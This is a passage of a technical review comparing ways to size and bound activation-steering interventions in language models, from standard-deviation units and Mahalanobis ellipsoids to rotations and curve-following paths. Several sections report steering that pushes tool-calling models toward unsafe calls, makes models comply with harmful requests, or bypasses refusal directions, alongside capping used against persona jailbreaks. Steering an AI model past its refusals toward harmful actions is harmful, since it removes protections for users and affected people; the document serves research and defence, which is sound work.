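$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (h_i-\mu)(h_i-\mu)^\top.$$

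The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each entry of $h$, and the other cells hold the covariances between pairs of entries. For a unit vector $u$, the projections $h\cdot u$ have variance $u^\top\Sigma u$. The Mahalanobis distance of an activation from the mean is

$$d_M(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}.$$

The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, called principal components, are perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. If $h$ lies $z_i$ standard deviations from the mean along component $i$, then $d_M(h)^2 = \sum_i z_i^2$. Replacing $h-\mu$ with a displacement $\delta$ in the definition of $d_M$ gives the Mahalanobis length of $\delta$.

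Suppose $d = 2$, the mean is zero, and the two entries are uncorrelated with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. The RMS activation over inputs and entries is $\sqrt{(100+0.01)/2} \approx 7.07$, so a step of length 1 is 0.14 RMS along either axis. But the same step is 0.1 standard deviations along the first axis and 10 along the second, so ordinary inputs often differ by that much along the first axis and almost never along the second.

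The standard deviation along a direction can also be misleading, as a diagonal step in the same example shows. Projections onto the diagonal have a standard deviation of 7.07, nearly all of which comes from the first axis. A step of that length moves the activation by 5 along each axis, which is half a standard deviation on the first and 50 on the second. In general, the Mahalanobis length of a step is at least its Euclidean length divided by the standard deviation along its direction, and the two are equal only along a principal component.

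Real activations also vary unevenly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) finds large differences in variance between individual activation entries just before the unembedding in each of the transformers it tests, which have one, two and four layers.

### Standard deviations along the steering direction

The simplest method needs one number per direction. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) used it early on to make LLaMA-7B more truthful. The method trains a linear probe on the output of each attention head to tell true answers from false ones, picks the $K$ heads with the most accurate probes, and shifts the output $x$ of each by

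$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is a unit direction and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that head's outputs along it. The best direction was the difference of means between true and false answers. The chosen setting was $K = 48$ and $\alpha = 15$. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, it raised a combined score for truth and informativeness from 30.5% to 43.5%. The cost on web text was a KL divergence of 0.40 and a rise in cross-entropy from 2.16 to 2.48.

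Fifteen standard deviations is far outside the range that a head produces by itself. The researchers used the standard deviation as a unit and chose the number of units with a sweep. The score rose and then fell as $\alpha$ grew. At $\alpha = 20$, a random direction gave a KL divergence of 0.02, while the difference of means gave 0.27. If the researchers scaled each direction by its own standard deviation, the two shifts probably also differed in length, which could explain part of that gap.

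The unit doesn't remove the need for tuning. When *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) applied the method to maths problems with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy ranged from 21.4% to 49.8% depending on the settings, and it collapsed at high strength.

### A robust scale and a rule for choosing the strength

A few extreme activations can inflate a standard deviation. If 99 projections have a standard deviation of 1 and the hundredth is 100 away from the rest, the standard deviation of all 100 is about 10. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, avoid this by using medians. They project each activation onto a unit reference direction to get $u_j$ and compute

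$$\sigma = 1.4826\;\text{median}_j\,\big|u_j - \text{median}_k\,u_k\big|.$$

The median absolute deviation of a normal distribution is 0.6745 standard deviations. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes $\sigma$ equal to the standard deviation for normal data, and outliers have little effect on $\sigma$.

Their subject is models that can call software tools, which sometimes propose a harmful call even while refusing in words. The steering direction is a weighted sum of activations, where a prompt's weight is the amount by which its share of unsafe responses exceeds the average. They scale this direction to length 1, call it $d$, and add $a\sigma d$ at one layer. A positive $a$ pushes towards unsafe calls. They choose $a$ as follows:

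1. Fix the layer and the direction using other scenarios. Then try magnitudes of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 with each sign, on 17 scenarios reserved for this step.
2. For positive strengths, measure the increase in valid tool calls that change something, with a system prompt that tells the model to refuse unethical requests. For negative strengths, measure the decrease without that instruction.
3. Discard any strength that lowers accuracy on legitimate tool tasks by more than five percentage points. Also discard it if it adds more than five points to the rate of malformed output, truncated output, unparsable calls, or repetitive or unprintable text.
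4. Find the largest improvement among the remaining strengths, and choose the smallest strength whose improvement is within one bootstrap standard error of it.
5. If no remaining strength helps, set $a = 0$.

The fourth step prefers a weaker push whenever the data can't clearly distinguish it from the best one. On separate test scenarios, the chosen strengths changed the share of unsafe responses as follows:

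| Model | $\sigma$ | Strength towards unsafe calls | Unsafe share | Strength away from them | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.75 | 8 | 0% → 76.5% | 0 | 2.4% (unchanged) |
| Ministral-3-8B | 2.36 | 1 | 2.9% → 9.1% | −0.25 | 20.6% → 14.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.54 | 4 | 53.9% → 73.3% | −4 | 69.5% → 42.8% |

The non-zero strengths span a factor of 32, so a change of one standard deviation does not have the same effect in every model. Qwen's strength of 8 is the largest that Bonás and colleagues tried, so a larger one might have worked better. Qwen's zero reflects a lack of data. Without steering, the model made no eligible calls in 340 attempts, so there was nothing to reduce.

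The capability check used 86 tasks, so a strength could pass even if the model solved four fewer of them. The check seems to have worked well enough, since accuracy on 914 other tasks changed by between −2.8 and +1.2 points across all the interventions.

Within a model, every direction uses the $\sigma$ of the reference direction, so random controls have the same length as the directions under test. But $a$ measures distance in standard deviations only for the reference direction. Even for that direction, $\sigma$ describes activations at the last token of the prompt, whereas the push applies to every token.

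### Keeping a projection within its natural range

Another use of the same projections is to move an activation only when it leaves its usual range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did this to stop chat models from drifting out of their default character. They had models play 275 roles, such as a pirate or an oracle, and subtracted the mean activation over all roles from the mean in ordinary Assistant mode. With $v$ as the resulting direction, at length 1, activation capping is

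$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h\cdot v - \tau,\;0).$$

If the projection $h\cdot v$ is below $\tau$, the formula raises it to $\tau$, and otherwise it changes nothing. The displacement has length $\tau - h\cdot v$ in the first case and zero in the second, so no one has to choose a coefficient.

Lu and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ from the distribution of projections over 912,000 responses. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best trade-off. Capping worked only when they applied it at several layers at once (8 of 64 in Qwen3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B). On 1,100 jailbreak prompts with instructions to adopt a harmful character, capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four capability benchmarks. They chose the best settings by these same scores, so the 60% figure is probably somewhat optimistic.

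It is less clear how often the cap changes an activation. A floor at the 25th percentile should move a quarter of the calibration activations. But Lu and colleagues also report that the average Assistant projection is at about the 25th percentile. This is odd for a direction that points towards the Assistant, because most role-play should fall below the Assistant average. If they counted percentiles from the Assistant end, the cap would move about three quarters of the calibration activations.

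Capping also guarantees a natural value for only one projection. Suppose two entries each have mean zero and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.99. The activation (−2, −2) is at a Mahalanobis distance of 2, which is not unusual. Raising the first entry to its mean gives (0, −2), at a distance of 14, because the two values almost never occur together even though each is within its usual range.

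*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) caps the cosine between the activation and the direction instead, so the limit doesn't depend on the activation's length. The floor is halfway between the tail of the distribution of cosines recorded when the model describes a concept in coherent English and the tail of the distribution recorded when it acts the concept out.

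### Limiting length after whitening

To take all the correlations into account, one can whiten the activations:

$$y = \Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\mu).$$

Whitened activations have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations, and ordinary length in this space is Mahalanobis length in the original one. A ball in whitened space is therefore an ellipsoid in the original space, a fact that *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers* (2026) uses to limit changes to a classifier's inputs. For steering along a fixed $v$ with a limit of $R$, the largest coefficient is

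$$\alpha = \frac{R}{\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}}.$$

With $R = 1$, the two-axis example allows a step of 10 along the first axis, 0.1 along the second and 0.14 along the diagonal.

If a method also searches for the direction, the limit influences which one it finds. Let $g$ be the gradient of some outcome. The first-order effect of a displacement is $g\cdot\delta$, and writing $\delta = \Sigma^{1/2}y$ turns it into $(\Sigma^{1/2}g)\cdot y$. For a fixed length of $y$, this is largest when $y$ is parallel to $\Sigma^{1/2}g$, so

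$$\delta = R\,\frac{\Sigma g}{\sqrt{g^\top\Sigma g}}.$$

If the outcome is equally sensitive to both entries in the two-axis example, this displacement is 10,000 times as large along the first axis as along the second. A search under this limit will find directions in which activations already vary a lot.

The formulas need $\Sigma^{-1}$, which gives the most weight to the smallest eigenvalues, the ones a sample estimates worst. For 4,096-dimensional normal data with a true variance of 1 in every direction, 16,384 independent samples give estimated eigenvalues from about 0.25 to 2.25, so some directions look half as wide as they are. The activations used for the estimate have an average squared distance of 4,096, by construction, while new activations from the same distribution average about 5,460. A threshold fitted on the first group would therefore reject practically every new natural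 activation, so researchers need to set it on held-out data. Tokens from the same document are also correlated, which makes the effective sample smaller than the token count.

With fewer samples than dimensions, $\Sigma$ has no inverse. Two common repairs treat the unobserved directions in opposite ways. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) estimates covariances from 600 activations, to compare directions rather than limit steps, and adds 0.001 to every eigenvalue. In a direction that the sample doesn't cover, this constant alone would make a step of length 1 count as about 32 standard deviations. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) uses a pseudoinverse, which leaves unobserved directions out, and reports that this systematically shortens whitened vectors. If used to limit steering, the first repair would allow only very small steps in unobserved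 directions, and the second would not limit those steps.

### The largest step inside an ellipsoid

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, use the Mahalanobis distance to set a new coefficient for every token and layer. They collect activations at the last prompt token and separate the prompts on which the model shows the target behaviour (the positive group) from those on which it doesn't. The steering vector $v$ is the difference between the two groups' means. They keep enough leading principal components of the combined data to cover 40% of the variance, and compute the positive group's mean $\mu^+$ and covariance $\Sigma^+$ in this smaller space. The limit $\varepsilon$ is the 95th percentile of the positive group's distances from $\mu^+$.

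The coefficient is the largest $\alpha$ for which the steered activation stays within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu^+$. Let the columns of $C$ be the retained components and $m$ the mean of the combined data. Factor the covariance as $\Sigma^+ = LL^\top$ and define

$$w = L^{-1}\big(C^\top(h-m)-\mu^+\big), \qquad u = L^{-1}C^\top v.$$

Here $w$ is the whitened position of the unsteered activation relative to the positive group, and $u$ is the whitened steering vector. Steering moves the activation along a straight line, so the condition is

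$$\|w+\alpha u\|_2^2 \le \varepsilon^2.$$

Expanding the square gives $A\alpha^2 + B\alpha + D \le 0$, with

$$A = \|u\|_2^2, \qquad B = 2\,u\cdot w, \qquad D = \|w\|_2^2-\varepsilon^2.$$

If $B^2 \ge 4AD$, the line meets the ellipsoid, and the largest allowed coefficient is where it leaves:

$$\alpha = \frac{-B+\sqrt{B^2-4AD}}{2A}.$$

If the line misses the ellipsoid, the method uses $\alpha = -B/(2A)$, which gives the point of closest approach. In the two-axis example with both components kept, a target group centred on zero and $\varepsilon = 2$, an activation at (−10, 0) can move by 30 along the first axis, to (20, 0). An activation already past the far edge gets a negative coefficient, which moves it back.

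The method takes the largest allowed step, so whenever an activation's line crosses the ellipsoid, the method moves that activation to the ellipsoid's far edge. This includes activations in the middle of the positive group, which arguably need no steering.

The limit also doesn't count the part of the step outside the retained components. If we keep only the first component of the two-axis example, which holds 99.99% of the variance, a diagonal step from the mean can have a length of 28. That step moves 2 standard deviations along the first axis and 200 along the second. The movement along the second axis would contribute most to the full Mahalanobis distance, but here it isn't counted. The practical effect depends on how much of $v$ lies in the retained components, which the paper doesn't report.

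### What In-Distribution Steering achieved

Vogels and colleagues tested six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They steered only at layers where the steering vector also classified the behaviour reasonably well. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. For example, if the behaviour rises from 20% to 60% of answers, the score is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The score is negative if the behaviour becomes rarer. They also measured perplexity ($e$ raised to the cross-entropy), which is lower for more predictable text.

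One competitor adds a fixed multiple of the difference of means. Another, MERA, uses

$$\alpha = \max\left(0,\;\frac{\lambda - v\cdot h}{\|v\|_2^2}\right),$$

which raises $v\cdot h$ to $\lambda$ whenever it is lower. This is the same operation as activation capping, but $\lambda$ came from tuning on a spam-classification task, not from the natural range of each behaviour. Averaged over the six models, the results were:

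| Method | Score, one-token answers (7 datasets) | Score, free text (3 datasets) | Perplexity, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.38 | 0.54 | 4.7 |
| MERA | 0.32 | 0.18 | 7.7 |
| Fixed coefficient of 1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Fixed coefficient of 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 4.6 |

MERA's poor average on free text comes from a single task, getting models to comply with harmful requests. It scored −0.22 on that task, and its perplexity reached 27.5 in one model. On the other two tasks it did about as well as In-Distribution Steering. This fits the idea that how well a floor on a projection works depends on how well it is calibrated.

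The comparison with fixed coefficients is less convincing. Vogels and colleagues tried only two values. On the harmful-request task, a fixed coefficient of 1 scored 0.84 and their method scored 0.86, but the fixed coefficient had lower average perplexity. Their method also applied more steering in total. In Gemma-2-2B, its coefficient averaged 0.12 to 0.33 over all layers and tokens, compared with 0.08 for the fixed coefficient of 1. A sweep over fixed coefficients at the same layers would show how much of the gain comes from adapting to each activation.

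Loosening the threshold improved the steering score only slightly on average, so the effect of steering doesn't seem to change sharply at the 95th percentile. Perplexity may also miss some of the damage. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found no clear relation between perplexity and the coherence of steered text, and in Qwen2.5-7B perplexity rose by similar amounts in both steering directions.

### Large shifts that the total distance hides

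If natural activations follow a normal distribution, the squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum of $d$ independent terms, each with mean 1 and variance 2. The sum has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$, or about 4,096 ± 90 for $d = 4096$.

Shifting an activation by 3 standard deviations along one principal component changes the sum by $9 + 6z$, where $z$ is the activation's starting position on that component. For $z$ between −1 and 1, the sum grows by 3 to 15, which is too small to notice against a spread of 90. Yet the same shift would take an average activation beyond 99.8% of natural values in that direction.

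The distance becomes more sensitive with fewer dimensions. Here is how far an activation with an average squared distance must move along one component (starting from $z = 0$) to cross the 95th percentile:

| Dimensions | Required shift |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 standard deviations |
| 100 | 4.9 |
| 4,096 | 12.2 |

This is a good reason to keep few components, although the distance then doesn't measure changes outside them. In the ablation by Vogels and colleagues, keeping 30% to 42% of the variance gave the best and most stable scores. A researcher who wants to stay in the natural range should also check the projection onto the steering direction, because the total distance can look normal when that projection is extreme.

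### Empty regions inside the ellipsoid

In 4,096 dimensions, nearly all normally distributed activations lie at a Mahalanobis distance of about 64 from the mean, and none come close to it. Under a limit on this distance, the mean would still count as the safest point, because its distance is zero.

Clusters cause a similar problem in few dimensions. Suppose half the activations lie around −10 along some direction and half around +10, each group with a standard deviation of 1. The overall standard deviation is about 10. The midpoint is the overall mean, so its distance is zero, even though it is 10 of either group's standard deviations from that group's centre. If the clusters belong to different stable regions, of the kind Janiak and colleagues describe, the output may change fastest at the midpoint.

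*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, makes a related criticism of principal components. It argues that much of the interesting structure in activations depends on the region or the context, and that variance alone can't capture it. Vogels and colleagues fit the ellipsoid to the positive group only, which removes the most obvious pair of clusters. Curved shapes need other methods, such as fitting a curve through the data.

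### Low variance and causal importance

A direction in which activations hardly vary can still matter to the output. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, found that 2 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance after block 3. Keeping only the top 8 components in blocks 3 to 8, about 95% of the variance, raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 components, about 99.9% of the variance, still raised it to 145. Removing the remaining 0.1% therefore had a substantial effect, but it meant discarding 512 dimensions in several blocks, so the result is little evidence about any one of them.

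*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) studies a recurrent network that controls a simulated agent. It reports that clamping the sixth principal component, which accounts for 4.1% of the variance, reduced the agent's performance by 93% when it had no location cues.

Salfati also added noise along each of GPT-2's principal components, at 1% of the activation's length, and found that, averaged over tokens, the model was roughly equally sensitive to all 768 directions. This seems to conflict with Shafran and Geva's finding of a small number of sensitive directions, but those directions change with the context, so averaging could hide them. If sensitivity is about equal, pushes of one standard deviation have very unequal effects, while pushes of equal length have similar ones. In the two-axis example, a push of one standard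 deviation along the first axis would have 100 times the effect of one along the second.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, weight displacements in nearly the opposite way to the Mahalanobis distance. Their measure of unintended damage is

$$\delta^\top S\,\delta, \qquad S = \mathbb{E}[hh^\top],$$

which equals $\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta$ if the mean is zero. In the two-axis example, a step of length 1 costs 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, whereas its squared Mahalanobis length is 0.01 and 100. Their reasoning is that activations vary most along the directions of frequently used features, so a push there disturbs more of what the model represents. The Mahalanobis distance instead measures how unusual the displacement is, and there is no reason why the two should agree.

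Their experiments don't show which weighting predicts damage better. In Qwen2.5-14B, the measure's correlation with accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks, but the data points came from different steering strengths, and almost any measure of size grows with strength. A more informative test compares their method with the same kind of length-preserving steering under equal weights for all directions. The weighting made little difference across four models. Average accuracy differed by at most 0.33 percentage points, and the jailbreak success rate changed by −0.7 to +2.1 points.

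Low variance can have different causes, which call for different treatment. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) finds that features that are harder to compute account for less of the variance in a network's activations, and that much smaller interventions can flip them. Standard deviations are a sensible unit for such features because their whole effect occurs within a narrow range.

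Activations can also vary little along a direction because the sample lacks the inputs that use it. In text without harmful requests, activations may barely move along a refusal direction, and a strict Mahalanobis limit would then rule out the step that makes the model refuse. A researcher who found no effect under that limit could wrongly conclude that the direction has no causal role. Without the limit, a researcher could make the opposite error, since a large step may activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. Researchers can run the sweep past the limit and report the number of standard deviations at which the effect appears, which at least makes it possible to check whether activations in a broader sample reach that far.

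## Moving along a sphere or a fitted curve

Capping a projection or keeping activations inside an ellipsoid around the data limits how far a push can go, but the push still follows a straight line. Other methods allow long moves along a curved path that follows the shape of the activations. The simplest such shape is a sphere centered at zero, which consists of all vectors of a given length.

### Rotating an activation at constant norm

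Let $\hat v$ be the steering direction at length 1 and $\varphi$ the angle between it and the activation. If $\hat w$ is the unit vector along the part of $h$ perpendicular to $\hat v$, then

$$h = \|h\|_2\,(\cos\varphi\;\hat v + \sin\varphi\;\hat w).$$

Turning the activation towards $\hat v$ by an angle $\theta$ gives

$$h' = \|h\|_2\,\big(\cos(\varphi-\theta)\;\hat v + \sin(\varphi-\theta)\;\hat w\big).$$

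The norm stays the same because the squares of the sine and cosine add up to 1. The displacement has length $2\|h\|_2\sin(\theta/2)$, so the relative dose is

$$\eta = 2\sin(\theta/2)$$

at every layer and in every model. A turn of 30° is a dose of 0.52, and a turn of 60° is a dose of 1. Turning by the whole angle $\varphi$ leaves the activation pointing exactly along $\hat v$, which erases everything else it represented. For a random direction in 4,096 dimensions that takes a turn of nearly 90°, since the cosine is typically around 1/64.

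Adding a multiple of $\hat v$ moves the activation within the same plane, so it can reach the same direction. To arrive at a cosine of $\gamma$ with $\hat v$, the coefficient has to be

$$\alpha = \|h\|_2\left(\frac{\gamma\sin\varphi}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} - \cos\varphi\right),$$

and the activation's norm changes by a factor of $\sin\varphi/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$. Starting from 90°, a cosine of 0.7 makes it 40% longer. RMSNorm removes this difference from the next block's input. Rotation and matched addition therefore differ only in how much the later blocks' updates count relative to what is already in the stream.

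Giving every token the same target cosine rotates the least aligned tokens the most. In their version of rotation, Nguyen and colleagues instead set each token's target to a fixed multiple of the absolute value of its current cosine, so a token at 0.02 gets a target a tenth as large as a token at 0.2.

Matching the size of a rotation to that of an additive push is harder when the angle depends on the token. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) used a rotation whose angle varied with the activation's alignment, and matched its size to an additive push on neutral text. On the task text, some directions then received a larger intervention than the difference-of-means direction did at the same nominal budget.

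### Angular Steering and Selective Steering

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, chose rotation partly because activations grow with depth, which makes a fixed coefficient hard to tune, and partly because RMSNorm discards length. They rotate within one fixed plane. Its first axis, $b_1$, is a difference-of-means direction. The other axis, $b_2$, comes from the main way in which such directions differ between layers, and is perpendicular to $b_1$. If $h_P$ is the activation's projection onto the plane, then

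$$h' = h - h_P + \|h_P\|_2\,(\cos\theta\;b_1 + \sin\theta\;b_2).$$

Here $\theta$ is a position in the plane, so every activation ends at the same angle wherever it started. The part of the activation outside the plane doesn't change.

An angle within this plane is a poor measure of the displacement's size, which can't exceed $2\|h_P\|_2$. In a randomly chosen plane, with $d = 4096$, the projection is typically about 2% of the activation's length. Even a half-turn would be a dose of 0.044, the same as turning the whole activation by 2.5°. Planes that researchers choose for steering probably contain more of the activation. Vu and Nguyen also apply the rotation after every normalisation layer, twice per block, so small changes can add up.

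Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, instead turn each activation by an angle $\theta$ from wherever it is:

$$h' = h - h_P + R_\theta\,h_P,$$

where $R_\theta$ is the ordinary rotation within the plane. They apply it only at layers where the two groups of examples have mean projections of opposite sign onto the steering direction. They also state that Vu and Nguyen's formula fails to preserve the norm, but this is a mistake. The vector in brackets has length 1, so the new in-plane part is exactly as long as the old one, and the part outside the plane is the same as before. Their argument is that the formula changes the activation at $\theta = 0$, which is true, but what changes is its direction.

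In the Selective Steering paper's tests on eight models, Selective Steering never pushed perplexity above 2 at any angle, while two versions of Angular Steering often did, especially in small models. If both formulas preserve the norm, norm preservation can't explain this difference. The methods also differed in which layers they steered and in the type of rotation they used, so either could be responsible.

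*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) classes both methods as geodesic, but they follow shortest paths on the sphere only when the activation lies entirely in the plane. Any other activation traces a smaller circle, like a line of latitude.

### Are norms constant, and do concepts sit in the angle?

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) states the usual assumption that activation norms at a given layer are nearly constant across inputs. It treats activations as points on a sphere and uses the angle between them as the distance. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested this in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. At 75% of each model's depth, they measured the standard deviation of the norm as a percentage of its mean, averaged over ten collections of text:

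| Model | Last prompt token | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0 | 15.4 | 365 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0 | 12.5 | 140 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8 | 89.6 | 126 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8 | 15.7 | 150 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7 | 13.7 | 221 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2 | 11.0 | 479 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7 | 21.1 | 100 |

For the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, a sphere approximates the activations fairly well if it covers only comparable positions. It fits Gemma badly, which Aparin and Gaintseva attribute to that model's extra normalisation layers. The very large figures for all prompt tokens come mainly from the start of the prompt, especially the long first-token activations in Llama and Qwen models. This makes it more plausible that a single long activation inflated the mean that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen reported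 for Qwen3-1.7B. Rotation preserves each token's norm, so it doesn't need different tokens to have equal norms.

Moving along a sphere assumes that an activation's length carries no information about the concept. Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear probes for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment (on two datasets), using raw activations, activations scaled to length 1, or length alone. Probes trained on scaled activations were within one percentage point of those trained on raw activations in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. Probes trained on length alone scored between 45% and 58%, close to chance. This is unsurprising, because the model's blocks read only normalised activations. All four tasks are yes-or-no distinctions, so the result doesn't show whether length reflects how strongly a text expresses a concept.

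### Norms under strong rotation

Aparin and Gaintseva then rotated every token's activation to a fixed cosine with the concept direction, with and without lengthening the activation by 20%. In the table below, perplexity is shown as a multiple of the unsteered model's, and the gain is the average improvement on the four tasks in percentage points. The turn and dose are for an activation that starts perpendicular to the concept direction.

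| Target cosine | Turn | Dose | Perplexity, same norm | Perplexity, norm × 1.2 | Gain, same norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 17° | 0.30 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 30° | 0.52 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 |
| 0.7 | 44° | 0.76 | 152 | 83.5 | 3.5 |

At a cosine of 0.7, lengthening the activation by a factor of 1.2 gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 comparisons. That was the largest factor tested, so the best one may be higher. But a model whose perplexity has risen 83-fold is hardly usable. A cosine of 0.3 already gives most of the gain from steering, and there the norm makes almost no difference to perplexity. Adjusting the norm therefore helps mainly at strengths too high to be practical.

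Their explanation is that a longer activation has more capacity for information other than the steered concept. RMSNorm makes this unlikely, because multiplying the activation by 1.2 leaves the next block's input the same, with the concept taking up the same share of it. However, that block's update becomes 17% smaller relative to the residual stream. After a strong rotation, later blocks receive an unusual input, and a longer activation would reduce the relative size of the updates they compute from it. This also fits the finding that shortening the activation by 10% raised perplexity further, from 152 to 263 times the baseline.

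Damping doesn't explain everything, though. When Aparin and Gaintseva added the same multiple of the direction to every token, restoring the original norms afterwards made little difference at most strengths, although this too changes only the length. At high strengths, turning every token by the same angle did far more damage than adding a fixed vector and restoring the norm, even when the average cosine was matched. The first token may account for part of that gap. Its activation is very long, so adding a fixed vector barely turns it, whereas a fixed-angle rotation turns it as far as any other.

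They also tested rotations that disturb the rest of the activation. Keeping the norm and the target cosine fixed, they tilted the part perpendicular to the concept direction by 0.2 radians (11°), which raised perplexity by about another 22%. Any extra displacement would probably do some harm, so this is weak evidence that the shortest arc is special. Tilting towards high-variance directions raised perplexity by 32% to 43%, compared with 15% to 21% for random directions. Nguyen and colleagues' measure of collateral damage implies this order, whereas the Mahalanobis distance would make the high-variance tilt the smaller change. However, these figures come from only two settings of each kind.

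### When the straight line leaves the data

A sphere around zero only loosely describes where activations lie. For some concepts, they follow a much narrower shape, such as a loop through the days of the week. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are 154° apart, and the midpoint of the straight line between them is at radius $\cos 77° \approx 0.22$. That point is at least 0.81 from every day, so it represents none of them well. Restoring the norm doesn't reliably fix this, because the circle need not be centred at zero.

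Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fit the curve and steer along it. In Llama 3.1 8B, they proceed as follows:

1. Ask questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, record the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32, and reduce it to 64 principal components.
2. Average the activations that share a correct answer, which gives one point per day.
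3. Fit a smooth curve $s(u)$ through these points, closing it into a loop for weekdays and months. For letters and ages, the coordinate $u$ is the position in the sequence. For the loops, it is the angle in the first two principal components.
4. To steer from one day to another, change $u$ evenly and convert each value back into an activation.

The two kinds of path are

$$\underbrace{(1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1}_{\text{straight}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big)}_{\text{along the curve}},$$

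with $t$ running from 0 to 1. At 50 points on each path, Wurgaft and colleagues inserted the activation into the model and recorded the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. Moving along the curve shifted probability through neighbouring days in order. On the straight path, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes overtook every day of the week.

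To measure this, they fitted another curve to the model's ordinary output distributions and calculated how far the steered outputs were from it. The distance between two distributions was $-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_iq_i}$, which is zero when they are identical.

They also ran the experiment in reverse. Starting from a straight line between two activations, an optimiser adjusted the path until the outputs followed the curve of natural outputs. If activation geometry governs behaviour, the optimised path should bend towards the activation curve. Here $R^2$ measures how closely a path follows that curve, with 1 for a perfect match:

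| Task | Output distance, along the curve | Output distance, straight | $R^2$, optimised path | $R^2$, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The reverse experiment is informative because the optimiser wasn't given the activation curve. But it was helped by being limited to the first 32 principal components of natural activations, and $R^2$ ignores movement in directions that the curve doesn't use. On every task except weekdays, Wurgaft and colleagues also penalised unusual norms to keep the optimiser from using what they call a high-norm shortcut. So unnatural activations, well away from the curve, can apparently produce natural-looking outputs too.

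They found similar results for a 5 × 5 grid of words that the model learned from its prompt. The fitted shape in this case is a curved sheet, and moving along one of its coordinates changed either the horizontal or the vertical position on the grid, with little effect on the other.

### Was it the curve?

On average, steering along the curve kept outputs 2.8 times closer to natural ones than steering along the straight line did. But the straight-line intervention replaced the whole activation vector with an average over several prompts, while the curved one replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the current prompt's activation. Keeping the rest could by itself make the outputs more natural.

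Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, compared the two paths within the same 64 dimensions, on the same four tasks in the instruction-tuned version of the model. They added a learned path that needs neither labelled prompts nor a known order. For this they trained a small network, the encoder, so that distances between encoded activations match distances between the model's output distributions over the possible answers. With $J$ now the encoder's Jacobian, they choose the path that minimises

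$$\sum_k\sqrt{\|J\,\Delta_k\|_2^2 + \epsilon\,\|\Delta_k\|_2^2},$$

where the $\Delta_k$ are short steps and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. This is close to the output-based measure of size, $\delta^\top G\,\delta$, applied to one short step after another. The output distances, on a scale not comparable with the previous table, were:

| Task (possible answers) | Straight line | Labelled curve | Learned path |
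|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays (7) | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months (12) | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters (22) | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages (91) | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

The labelled curve now has no clear advantage over the straight line. The weekday result is weak evidence of this, because neither method steered the model well. The target was the model's most likely answer at the end of only 29% of these paths. For months and ages, both methods reached the target every time, and their scores were still close. It is therefore doubtful that the curve alone produced the 2.8-fold improvement.

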